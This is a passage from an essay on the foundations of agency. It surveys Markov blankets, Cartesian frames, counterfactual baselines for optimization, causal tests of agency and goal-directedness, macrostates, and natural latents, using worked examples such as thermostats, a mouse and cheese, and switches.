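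Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, concede that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most likely state moves. But they argue that the critique misinterprets how free energy relates to surprise (the −ln p term), especially where each has its minimum. This dispute concerns the inference claim. The two-room example is still enough to refute the step from local interaction to a blanket in the long-run probabilities.

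### Is the blanket in the world or in the model?

Pearl's blankets are part of a statistician's model, and a different model of the same hut could have a different blanket. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that many writers slide from this use of the term to one in which the blanket is an agent's physical boundary. They call the first kind "Pearl blankets" and the second "Friston blankets". A Friston blanket could settle questions such as where a mind ends, but it requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

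Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, is more pessimistic than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether minds extend beyond the body.

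The hut example supports some middle position. The wall carries all the heat between inside and outside, however anyone models it. But somebody chose which three temperatures to include in the calculation, and if we add the light coming through a window, the wall's temperature alone is no longer a blanket.

### Boundaries that move

The walker breathes, eats and sheds skin, so her boundary can't be a fixed set of atoms. Friston's 2013 paper excludes candle flames because gas streaming off the surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Critics replied that living things exchange matter too.

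Beck and Ramstead let the boundary move through the material. In a burning fuse, for example, it can be the point where the fuse reaches its ignition temperature. Their algorithm uses observations of many small elements over time to label each one as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change, but an element can't go from environment to object without first being part of the boundary.

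If boundaries can move, there are far too many of them. With purely local interactions, every element has a blanket at every moment, and so does every segment of an unburnt fuse. Even when boundaries stay still, finding them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all large cases. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a principle of parsimony. Their algorithm looks for the labelling that gives the simplest large-scale account of how the whole system behaves.

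They tried it on several simulations:

- Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls in which a ball that strikes one end sends a ball out at the other. A method with fixed labels always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its second most common answer made the still balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.
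- They trained the algorithm on 200 simulated fuses. Its best solutions labelled the flame as the object and followed it until it went out. Other runs settled on less sensible answers, such as calling the burnt part of the fuse the object.
- In a simulation where drifting particles gather into something like a cell, the algorithm could use up to eleven objects and used five. It gave the membrane a new label when the membrane changed form, and did the same with the nucleus. Eight particles between them kept switching labels.

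These results show that an algorithm can follow a boundary through changing material without being given the kind of object in advance. Beck and Ramstead say the results settle the debate about whether the framework can handle such objects. That claim is too strong for a few simulations, which don't test whether a flame infers anything. In the fuse, the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, not the flame. Beck and Ramstead also caution that this version of the algorithm, which uses linear approximations, can't be relied on for prediction.

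Newton's cradle is the most instructive case, because the algorithm found two reasonable answers. Beck and Ramstead recommend a good label because it compresses the data and helps with prediction, and two labels can be useful for different predictions. They don't think a good label has special metaphysical significance.

### One world, many frames

Scott Garrabrant has proposed a formalism, Cartesian frames, that doesn't require a single correct boundary between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair of options. One can write it as a matrix whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the environment's.

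Suppose a world contains two switches, and write UD for "left up, right down". If the agent sets the left switch and the environment sets the right one, the frame is

| | Right up | Right down |
|---|---|---|
| Left up | UU | UD |
| Left down | DU | DD |

We can divide the same four worlds differently by letting the agent decide whether the switches match, while the environment sets the left one:

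| | Left up | Left down |
|---|---|---|
| Match | UU | DD |
| Differ | UD | DU |

An agent can ensure something if one of its rows makes it true in every column. In the first frame, the agent can ensure that the left switch is up but not that the switches match. In the second frame, the reverse is true. Exchanging the rows and columns swaps the agent and the environment.

The formalism also makes sense of observation without assuming an input channel. In the first frame, the agent has to set its switch without regard to the other one. Suppose we add two rows, "copy the right switch" and "do the opposite":

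| | Right up | Right down |
|---|---|---|
| Left up | UU | UD |
| Left down | DU | DD |
| Copy | UU | DD |
| Opposite | DU | UD |

The agent can now follow any plan of the form "do this if the right switch is up, and that otherwise", which is what Garrabrant means by being able to observe the right switch. Input is therefore a property of the set of options, and Emmy can have input without a screen. The "copy" row also resembles one of Flint's optimizing systems, because it reaches the same target, matching switches, whatever the environment does. Flint's definition requires more, because the disturbances it considers can also affect the optimizer itself.

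A frame assumes that every row can occur with every column. If two copies of one program set the two switches, only UU and DD ever occur, and the first frame contains two worlds that can't happen. A frame that fits has a single column, with UU and DD as the agent's two options, so the agent controls both switches. This is one way to express Emmy's problem with the second robot, but the matrix doesn't solve it, because someone still has to decide which combinations are possible.

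Cartesian frames show that we can define a division between agent and environment without locality, because we could write the same matrices for a world in which everything influences everything else. Locality and weak coupling give us a reason to prefer some divisions to others. In the second frame, an agent that controls whether the switches match, without controlling either switch alone, would need a mechanism that reaches both switches, and in a local world that mechanism must have a location.

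### Can we find the boundary first?

The first section described a circular definition, in which the environment is whatever is not the agent and the agent is whatever acts on the environment. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm avoids this circle by finding objects from observations of small elements, without any definition of an agent. But someone has to choose what to observe, how many objects to allow and how to measure simplicity. Universal distributions require the last choice too, because the simplicity of a function depends on the machine used to describe it. In a strongly local world, many different choices will probably lead to similar boundaries, just as most people agree about where a stone ends. For Newton's cradle, however, the algorithm gave two answers under the same set of choices.

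The boundaries of things are also easier to find than the boundaries of agents. The hut and the flame both have boundaries. An animal has many, and *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as an almost endless nesting of blankets, including one between brain and body. Filan's puzzle about the liver and the bank balance therefore remains, because the liver and the man both have boundaries and we can't tell from these which of them is optimizing the balance.

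So we can find a boundary before we identify an agent, but it will be only one of many candidates. To choose among them, we need a further test, such as whether the system inside the boundary would behave differently if someone changed what its actions lead to.

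## Separable causes: comparing the world with and without the agent

Filan's puzzle about the liver and the bank balance arises because we give credit for an outcome by comparing what happened with a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. There are several ways to choose the baseline.

### The bottle cap

The simplest baseline is the world without the system. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* describes a common type of definition, in which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. By this definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle, since the water would probably evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed. *Defining optimization* lists the cap as a difficult case because adding it is a small change that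 drastically reduces the range of states the water can reach.

Filan admits that the cap isn't a very compelling counterexample. Yudkowsky could reply that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimizer". The liver is harder to dismiss because it is complicated. Also, given how the rest of the body works, hardly anything else the liver could do would raise the bank balance much, so the liver looks as good compared with random behaviour as it does compared with deletion.

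One commenter suggested that the definition picks out things downstream from an optimizer, since a designer made the cap and evolution made the liver. Filan answered that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

The definition can also miss real optimizers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined people who choose an action that someone else would otherwise have forced on them. Filan adapts such cases in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a caretaker keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching a heater on and off, and an automatic system would take over if she stopped. The room would be just as warm without her, so by the removal test she optimizes nothing, even though she is the one controlling the temperature.

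### Four baselines for a thermostat

Now suppose that a thermostat does the caretaker's job. It turns the heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. If the heater stays off, the room slowly settles at the outdoor temperature, and if it stays on, the room settles 20 degrees higher. The room's average temperature then depends on the baseline as follows:

| | 10 degrees outdoors | 5 degrees outdoors |
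|---|---|---|
| Thermostat working | 20 | 20 |
| No thermostat, wires apart (heater off) | 10 | 5 |
| No thermostat, wires joined (heater on) | 30 | 25 |
| A coin toss every minute sets the heater | about 20 | about 15 |
| Heater stuck at its last setting | 10 or 30 | 5 or 25 |

On the milder day, the thermostat brings the room 10 degrees closer to the target than deleting it would, but hardly any closer than random behaviour would. On the colder day, it brings the room either 15 or 5 degrees closer than deleting it would, depending on what we do with the loose wires. Touchette and Lloyd's baseline, the best control without feedback, would give another figure.

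None of these procedures needs an "agency detector", although Demski suspected that any explicit procedure for constructing a baseline would. Deletion requires a component to delete and something to put in its place. Random behaviour requires an output, a list of its possible settings and a probability for each. Freezing requires an output and a moment at which to freeze it. Someone could apply any of these procedures to every component of a house in turn without knowing which ones are agents. However, the procedures disagree with one another, and things like bottle caps pass their tests.

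### Changing one thing at a time

All of these baselines assume that we can change the thermostat while the heater, the walls and the weather go on working as before. We can write the room as two rules:

- The heater is on when the room is below 20 degrees, and off otherwise.
- The room's average temperature is the outdoor temperature plus 20 degrees times the fraction of the time that the heater is on.

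An intervention on the heater replaces the first rule, for instance with "the heater is always off", and leaves the second unchanged. The temperature may change, but it still depends on the heater in the same way. Judea Pearl's structural causal models represent a system as a set of such rules, one for each variable. Replacing one rule at a time gives the effect of intervening on each variable.

A world could have rules that can't be separated in this way. Suppose that two switches are always both up or both down. The left may copy the right, the right may copy the left, or both may copy something else. We could find out by setting one and watching the other. But if the laws of that world only list the permitted combinations, and no process can set one switch alone, then nothing determines what the right switch would have done had the left one been different, so "the world without this part"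 has no meaning there.

Separable causes are therefore a definition condition, in the first section's sense, for any definition that uses this kind of baseline. Flint's definition requires less, because the disturbances he considers change a system's state but not the laws by which it evolves.

### Testing whether a policy would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The bottle cap isn't an agent either, for the same reason.

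The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone swaps the two probabilities for the cheese's location, going right succeeds with probability only 0.3, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

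The procedure for finding agents has four steps.

1. List the variables of interest: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Give each of them a second variable that represents its mechanism, meaning the way it depends on its causes. The three mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese.
2. For each pair of variables, fix all the others by intervention, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. In this example, arrows run from the ice and the cheese placement to the mouse's decision rule.
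3. Check each arrow between mechanisms twice. First, cut off everything that the variable at its start affects. If the response continues, that variable matters for its own sake. Then restore those effects and cut off everything that the responding variable affects. If the response now stops, it was a response to what the action would bring about.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, the variable at its start is a utility, something the agent values for its own sake, and the variable at its end is a decision.

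The arrow from the cheese placement passes both checks. The arrow from the ice fails the first, because the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese. If that position no longer affected whether the mouse got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice.

The mouse has to be able to find out about these changes. Kenton and colleagues imagine a series of many trials, where the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. An intervention on a mechanism changes every trial, so the mouse can adapt to it, but an intervention on an ordinary variable changes only one trial, so the mouse can't learn about it in time to adapt.

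This test handles Filan's cases better than removal does. If employers started paying people more for being ill, the man might change his habits, but his liver would work as before, so the test counts the man, not his liver, as optimizing the bank balance. The caretaker also passes, because if an experimenter disabled the automatic system and told her that the heater now cools the room, she would start switching it on when the room was too warm. However, Filan hopes for a definition that one could check by reading a system's code without running it, and this test requires experiments, or at least a good idea of how they would turn out.

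### Is a thermostat an agent?

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler that lowers the room's temperature by 20 degrees when it is on. It is 10 degrees outdoors and 19 in the room. The thermostat switches the cooler on because the room is below 20. The room gets colder, so the cooler stays on, and the room settles at −10 degrees. The thermostat would follow the same rule however many cold days passed, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent.

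But if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired it the other way round. So the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't if it no longer learns. They consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

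This is a fair point, but it makes the test worse at picking out agents. A bottle cap together with its designer is also an agent, since the designer would have made a different cap for a different bottle. So before running the test we have to decide how much of a thing's history belongs to it, which is the boundary problem again, in time instead of space.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies all decisions and utilities correctly, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must choose a best policy after every intervention and break ties in a fixed order. When two agents share a goal, as when a robot helps a person get what they want, the procedure merges them into one.

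This test is also in some tension with the separability it relies on. Many researchers who study causes assume that changing one mechanism leaves all the others as they were. For instance, the way air temperature depends on altitude is the same in every country. An agent's decision rule breaks this assumption because it changes when the mechanisms that determine the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the assumption fails for systems that contain agents, but the test still needs it to hold for most of the world. The mouse stands out because its rule responds to the placement of the cheese while the ice doesn't. If every mechanism shifted whenever any other did, an experimenter could still hold them all fixed, but the responses would no longer distinguish the mouse from the ice.

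### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For a policy π and a utility function U, one calculates MEG as follows.

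1. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions for a system that pursues U with more or less skill, with no other assumptions about it.
2. Choose the policy π* in this range that best predicts the actual behaviour.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

For a single decision D with n options, the result is

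MEG = E[ln π*(D | what the system observes)] − ln(1/n),

where E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives an 80% chance that the mouse goes towards the cheese, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A prediction of 50% for each side would average ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit. Doubling the utility of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system that can't affect the utility scores zero.

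MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares with a cliff, wind and a goal. When they made an initially good policy more random, its score fell almost to zero. In a separate experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a purpose. But when the program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behavior better than the enlarged one.

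By this measure, the thermostat gets the highest score possible for a choice between two options, 0.69 per decision, because it observes whether the room is too cold or too warm and always picks the option that moves the room towards 20 degrees. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat always picks the wrong option and still scores 0.69, because a policy that reliably minimizes a utility is as predictable as one that maximizes it. (MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of the measure that would make this score negative.) Even the bottle cap scores 0.69 if we say it could have been on or off the bottle and was always on. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and 0.69 is only one bit, which is not much evidence. But the cap shows that this measure, like Yudkowsky's, doesn't show whether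 a system does the right thing for a reason.

To use the measure, someone must specify which variables are the decisions, which ones the goal might concern, and which utility functions to consider. They must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, because records of what the system did aren't enough. The score describes behaviour only in the situations that actually arise, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if an early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking at behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from accidental ones.

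They also make the serious criticism that nothing in the earlier test determines what counts as a mechanism. We can treat the position of the cheese as something the mouse observes or as part of the mechanism that delivers the cheese. The causal structure is the same either way, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the second version. The thermostat has the same problem. If we add a sensor that detects whether it controls a heater or a cooler, and wire it to reverse its rule for a cooler, its behaviour adapts to the effects of its actions. How we draw the diagram determines whether this is a policy that changed or one fixed policy with an extra input.

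### Does causation presuppose agents?

Both definitions explain agency in terms of causes, so they would be circular if causes had to be explained in terms of agents, as Peter Menzies and Huw Price did in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). They proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains causes without agents. Roughly, A causes B if some intervention on A would change B. An intervention is a causal process that comes from outside in a suitable way, and it has "no essential connection with human action", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

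A book that falls on the heater's switch can be an intervention for finding out what the heater does to the room, but a gust of wind that presses the switch and also cools the room can't, because it affects the room by a second route. So we need to know something about causes to recognize an intervention. *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity* (Gijsbers and de Bruin, 2014) doesn't treat this as an error in Woodward's analysis, but says it leaves unexplained how anyone could begin to learn about causes. The paper's answer is that people start with a more primitive notion of agency and can build the interventionist notion from it.

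Menzies and Price face a similar objection, since "bringing about" is already a causal notion. They reply that everyone can learn this notion from direct experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without a definition. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, defends this reply but concedes that it wouldn't help someone who wanted to construct causation out of agency, because agency is already a kind of causation. He would rather explain why creatures like us think and talk in causal terms. A theorist can use causal language to describe what those creatures do without circularity, as long as the creatures didn't need that language to do it.

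Whether a causal definition of agency is circular therefore depends on which of these views it is combined with.

- With agency as the raw material of causation, it is circular. To find out whether the caretaker is an agent, we ask what she would do if someone reversed the heater. The answer would depend on causal facts, which would depend on what agents can bring about, so we would already need to know what an agent is.
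- With Price's account of how people come to use causal concepts, it isn't circular. The account describes where the experimenter's concepts came from, and the experimenter can still apply them to a thermostat.
- With Woodward's view, it isn't circular either, because causes and interventions are defined through each other without any mention of agents. The definition of agency then takes causation as given, just as Woodward does, since he doesn't claim to reduce causation to anything else.
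- With Gijsbers and de Bruin's solution, it is circular only if the primitive notion of agency is the one that the definition is supposed to explain. A child's practical ability to push things and see what happens doesn't require a theory of agents.

Woodward's view fits the question of what the world must be like most directly, because it allows a world to have separable causes before it has any agents. (It doesn't by itself explain why causes come before their effects, which may depend on the low-entropy past.)

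Even then, someone has to choose the variables. If the caretaker cares about her guests' comfort, but the list includes only the room's temperature, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will label the temperature as what she values. If the list leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the effects will look like decisions. The variables must also be able to vary independently. A list can't include both the average temperature of a house and the temperature of every room, because nobody can raise the average while every room stays the same. The temperature of a room is itself an average over something like 10²⁷ molecules. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail may affect whether their procedure finds any agents, and it is far from obvious that it would find the caretaker in a list of molecular positions.

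## Stable large-scale variables: what a goal can refer to

A caretaker who wants a warm room has a goal about one number, the temperature, and doesn't care how each molecule in the room moves. Her goal relies on a coarse-graining, which groups together all the detailed states with the same temperature. We could group the same states in a vast number of other ways, but almost none would be useful for stating a goal or planning how to reach it.

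### Groupings with laws of their own

Suppose a cat lives in a kitchen and a bedroom, each with one chair. Where it will be in an hour depends, by chance, only on where it is now. A system like this is called a Markov chain. Each row of the table gives the probabilities for the next hour:

| Now | Kitchen chair | Kitchen floor | Bedroom chair | Bedroom floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
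| Kitchen floor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bedroom chair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Bedroom floor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If we group the four places by room, the probability that the cat is in a given room an hour later depends only on which room it is in now. From the kitchen chair, it is in the kitchen an hour later with probability 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. From the kitchen floor, the probability is 0.3 + 0.5, which is also 0.8. The cat stays in the bedroom with probability 0.8 too, whether it starts on the chair or the floor.

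Grouping the places into chairs and floors doesn't work. A cat on the kitchen chair has a 0.3 chance of being on a chair an hour later, while a cat on the bedroom chair has a 0.8 chance. The cat's history now matters too. If it is on a chair and equally likely to be in either room, it has a 0.55 chance of being on a chair in an hour. If it is on a chair at that point, its chance of being on one an hour later rises to about 0.71, because it is probably in the bedroom.

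Mathematicians call a chain lumpable with respect to a grouping if, for any groups A and B and any two states i and i′ in A,

Σ p(i, j) = Σ p(i′, j),

where p(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j and both sums run over the states j in B. Temperature comes close to meeting this condition, because how fast a room cools depends on how warm it is and hardly at all on which molecules carry the energy.

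Someone can still want the cat to be on a chair, but planning for that goal requires keeping track of the room as well. A goal can therefore be well defined without lumpability, though lumpability makes a variable useful to an agent that can't follow every detail. Lumpability also doesn't single out one grouping, since every chain is lumpable if we put all its states in one group or give each state its own group.

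### Macrostates

Physicists call the large-scale states of a system macrostates, and disagree about whether these belong to the system or reflect an observer's ignorance. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, argue that macrostates do both. If entropy were only a measure of ignorance, they write, an ice cube would melt when someone became ignorant enough about it. But if macrostates were purely objective, there should be one correct level of description, yet scientists successfully describe the same fluid both by a few totals for the whole system and by densities that vary from place to place.

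One definition of macrostates starts with what an observer can measure, which divides the detailed states into groups. If adding past measurements improves predictions made from the present one, the groups omit relevant information and the observer should divide them further. The macrostates are the groups in the coarsest division that keeps the original groups separate and makes the past irrelevant to prediction once the present group is known. For any set of measurements, there is only one such division.

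An observer who sees which room the cat is in already has macrostates. An observer who sees only whether the cat is on a chair has to divide the chair and floor groups further. Separating the two chairs is not enough, because the cat moves directly to the kitchen chair with probability 0.3 from the kitchen floor but never from the bedroom floor. Separating only the two floors fails for a similar reason, so this observer has to distinguish all four places.

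Shalizi and Moore cite proofs that such states predict future measurements as well as the entire past record could, while storing as little information about the past as possible. The system's dynamics determine the macrostates only once an observer has chosen what to measure, so the definition still depends on that choice.

### What survives at a distance

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, has a different reason for favouring some variables. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) compares the world to the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Physics is local, so information about a hot toaster reaches a distant thermometer only through many layers of air. If M₀ is the original state and M₁, M₂ and so on are the successive layers, each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it.

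1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can't increase as n grows, because no layer can restore what the previous one lost.
2. Mutual information can't fall below zero, so it approaches some limit. Far down the line, each layer must therefore pass on nearly all the information about M₀ that it received.
3. If a layer loses none of this information, then Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ give the same probabilities for M₀ whenever they occur together. Some function of Mₙ is therefore always equal to some function of Mₙ₊₁, and this shared value contains everything that either layer reveals about M₀.

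Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and its setting is reported from person to person, with each person making an error 1% of the time. The first person's report contains 0.92 bits of information about the switch. After a hundred people, the report is right only about 57% of the time and contains 0.013 bits.

In a closed box of gas, collisions scramble the molecules' positions, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. These are also the variables people use to describe a gas. An average can also persist when no single part of the system does. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error of typical size σ in each cut. The average length of the latest pieces stays within about σ of the original, because the errors of later generations mostly cancel.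 With only one copy per generation, the typical error after a hundred generations would be 10σ.

One commenter, Leon Lang, called the mathematics "pretty tautological". He reads the theorem as showing that it is enough to remember the probabilities for M₀, and that a finite amount of information can't keep shrinking by the same amount forever. He doesn't know how to find quantities like temperature in a general system. He also objects that the theorem is about what increasingly distant layers reveal about one fixed thing, while Wentworth wants to conclude that a summary of a nearby thing is enough to predict everything far away. These objections are fair. The theorem describes the form surviving information must take, but the physics of the gas determines that energy survives and molecular positions don't.

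The same loss limits what anyone can do to distant things. Suppose we want to set a remote switch by passing a message through the same hundred people, and without us the first message would be random. Always starting with "down" makes a one-bit difference to the first message. But the remote switch ends up down only 57% of the time, which differs from a random setting by 0.013 bits. In general, we can measure the difference an optimizer makes by Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the probabilities with the optimizer and q those without it. If the optimizer affects each layer only through the one before, this difference can't grow from layer to layer.

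This limits how precisely an optimizer can steer, but its effects can still be large, since a single shout can start an avalanche. This limit helps explain why useful goals are about large-scale variables. The caretaker can affect tomorrow's temperature by heating the walls tonight, but she can't plan where a particular molecule will be. To control something that doesn't carry over by itself, she has to act close to it or find a way to preserve her influence.

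Agents can also change which information lasts. If three people independently pass on the switch setting at each stage and the next stage uses the majority value, the error rate per stage falls from 1% to about 0.03%. After a hundred stages, 0.81 bits survive instead of 0.013. So which variables last depends on both the laws of physics and whether anyone has built something to preserve them.

### When two vocabularies must agree

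Two observers could predict the same measurements and still explain them with different unseen variables, which statisticians call latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's latent is guaranteed to translate into the other's. The question applies to people from different cultures, to humans and AI systems, and to old and new scientific theories.

Take two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

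- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. We can estimate it from either region and get nearly the same value. Once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

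The central theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines every latent that meets the redundancy condition. The exact case with two parts, X₁ and X₂, has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ determines Λ′.

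Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates. Alice's latent is redundant, so Bob's determines it, whatever else Bob's contains. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. Naturalness is also necessary to guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which requires it to be redundant.

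The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the observables, divide them into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and each use a latent that explains all of the dependence between the two parts. It tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and two batches of 1,000 flips. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

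A system that is slow in one respect and fast in others also has an approximate natural latent. If the door between the cat's rooms is nearly shut, so that the cat changes rooms with probability 0.001 an hour but otherwise moves about as before, its places now and ten hours from now share almost no information except the room. Knowing the later place leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the earlier room.

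Many systems have no natural latent. Suppose two switches agree 90% of the time, and each is up half the time. Only a constant can be computed with certainty from either switch alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they tend to agree. Using the first switch as the latent explains the agreement, but knowing the second switch still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first. An exact natural latent exists only when some value can be determined exactly from either part of the system and the two parts are independent given that value.

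If "the temperature of the room" is a natural latent, anyone who predicts the room well and explains how its parts are related has the information needed to understand what the caretaker wants, though they still have to work out which variable she means. The theorem still depends on the observer to some extent, because the two people must already agree on what the observables are and how to divide them. Regions of space are an obvious choice in a local world, but without locality it is much harder to see what would make them agree.

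### Any target can be small

The circularity from the first section has two halves: choosing the variables and choosing the measure. Without some restriction on the measure, calling a target small means nothing. For any set of states that is neither empty nor the whole space, and any number of bits b, we can give the set a total probability of 2⁻ᵇ and share the rest among the other states. Reaching the set then scores b bits.

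On the ten-switch board, 1,023 of the 1,024 states have at least one switch up. If we give these states a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the remaining probability to the state with all ten down, a board with any switch up scores 100 bits.

The laws of motion can narrow the choice of measure. We could require a measure that the dynamics leave unchanged, as Liouville's theorem ensures for volume in phase space. Under a reversible law on finitely many states, a measure meets this requirement exactly when it gives equal weight to all the states on each cycle. The law for the three switches has four cycles, whose relative weights we can still choose freely. If all the states lie on one cycle, only the uniform measure meets the requirement. In an ergodic world, the requirement would therefore determine what counts as small, but ergodicity also prevents optimization from lasting.

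But this measure applies to complete states, which include the surroundings. As with the ball that came to rest, a target that has been reached usually isn't small once we count the heat in its surroundings. A measure that makes the target small has to leave the surroundings out, so we still need a reason to prefer the variables that remain.

### Description length and the model that carries the goal

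Defining optimization as making the world easier to describe might avoid the need to choose a target. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) shows that every attempt to maximize expected utility can be restated this way, at least when there are finitely many states.

Given a probability model M₂, the most efficient code uses about −log₂ P(x | M₂) bits for the state x, so that likely states get short descriptions. For a utility function u, choose a positive number α and define

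P(x | M₂) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the description is then

−log₂ P(x | M₂) = log₂ Z − αu(x).

Since Z and α are fixed, raising expected utility shortens the expected description, and vice versa. We can also start with a model M₂ that gives every state nonzero probability and use log₂ P(x | M₂) as the utility.

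Suppose someone wants as many as possible of the first seven switches down. With α = 1, the model gives each of these switches a 2/3 probability of being down, and each of the last three a probability of 1/2. Each of the first seven takes 0.58 bits to describe if it is down and 1.58 if it is up. The whole board takes about 14.1 bits with those seven up and about 7.1 with them down, so lowering any one of them saves one bit.

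Someone who wants the seven switches up would use the opposite model, in which each lowered switch adds one bit to the description. The physical change is the same in both cases, so the board alone doesn't determine which description is shorter. M₂ specifies what the world is being optimized toward, as Wentworth explains in the comments, and does not predict how the board will behave. The equivalence therefore moves the goal from the utility function into the model.

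The restatement does fix a problem with measuring control by entropy, which stays the same when an optimizer moves the world from one known state to another. M₁ is an ordinary prediction of how the world will turn out, given what the optimizer does. The expected length of the description is the entropy of the world under M₁ plus the relative entropy Σ P(x | M₁) log₂ [P(x | M₁) / P(x | M₂)], which measures how far M₁ is from M₂. If all ten switches are known to be up and someone lowers the first seven, the entropy stays at zero, but the description gets seven bits shorter.

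The number of bits still depends on α, which preferences don't determine. Setting α = 2 leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but each lowered switch then saves two bits. A commenter called localdeity objected that if someone likes a randomly chosen three quarters of 2¹⁰⁰ states and dislikes the rest, getting what they want shortens the description only from 100 bits to about 99.6, however much they care. Wentworth considers this desirable, because such a large target is easy to hit.

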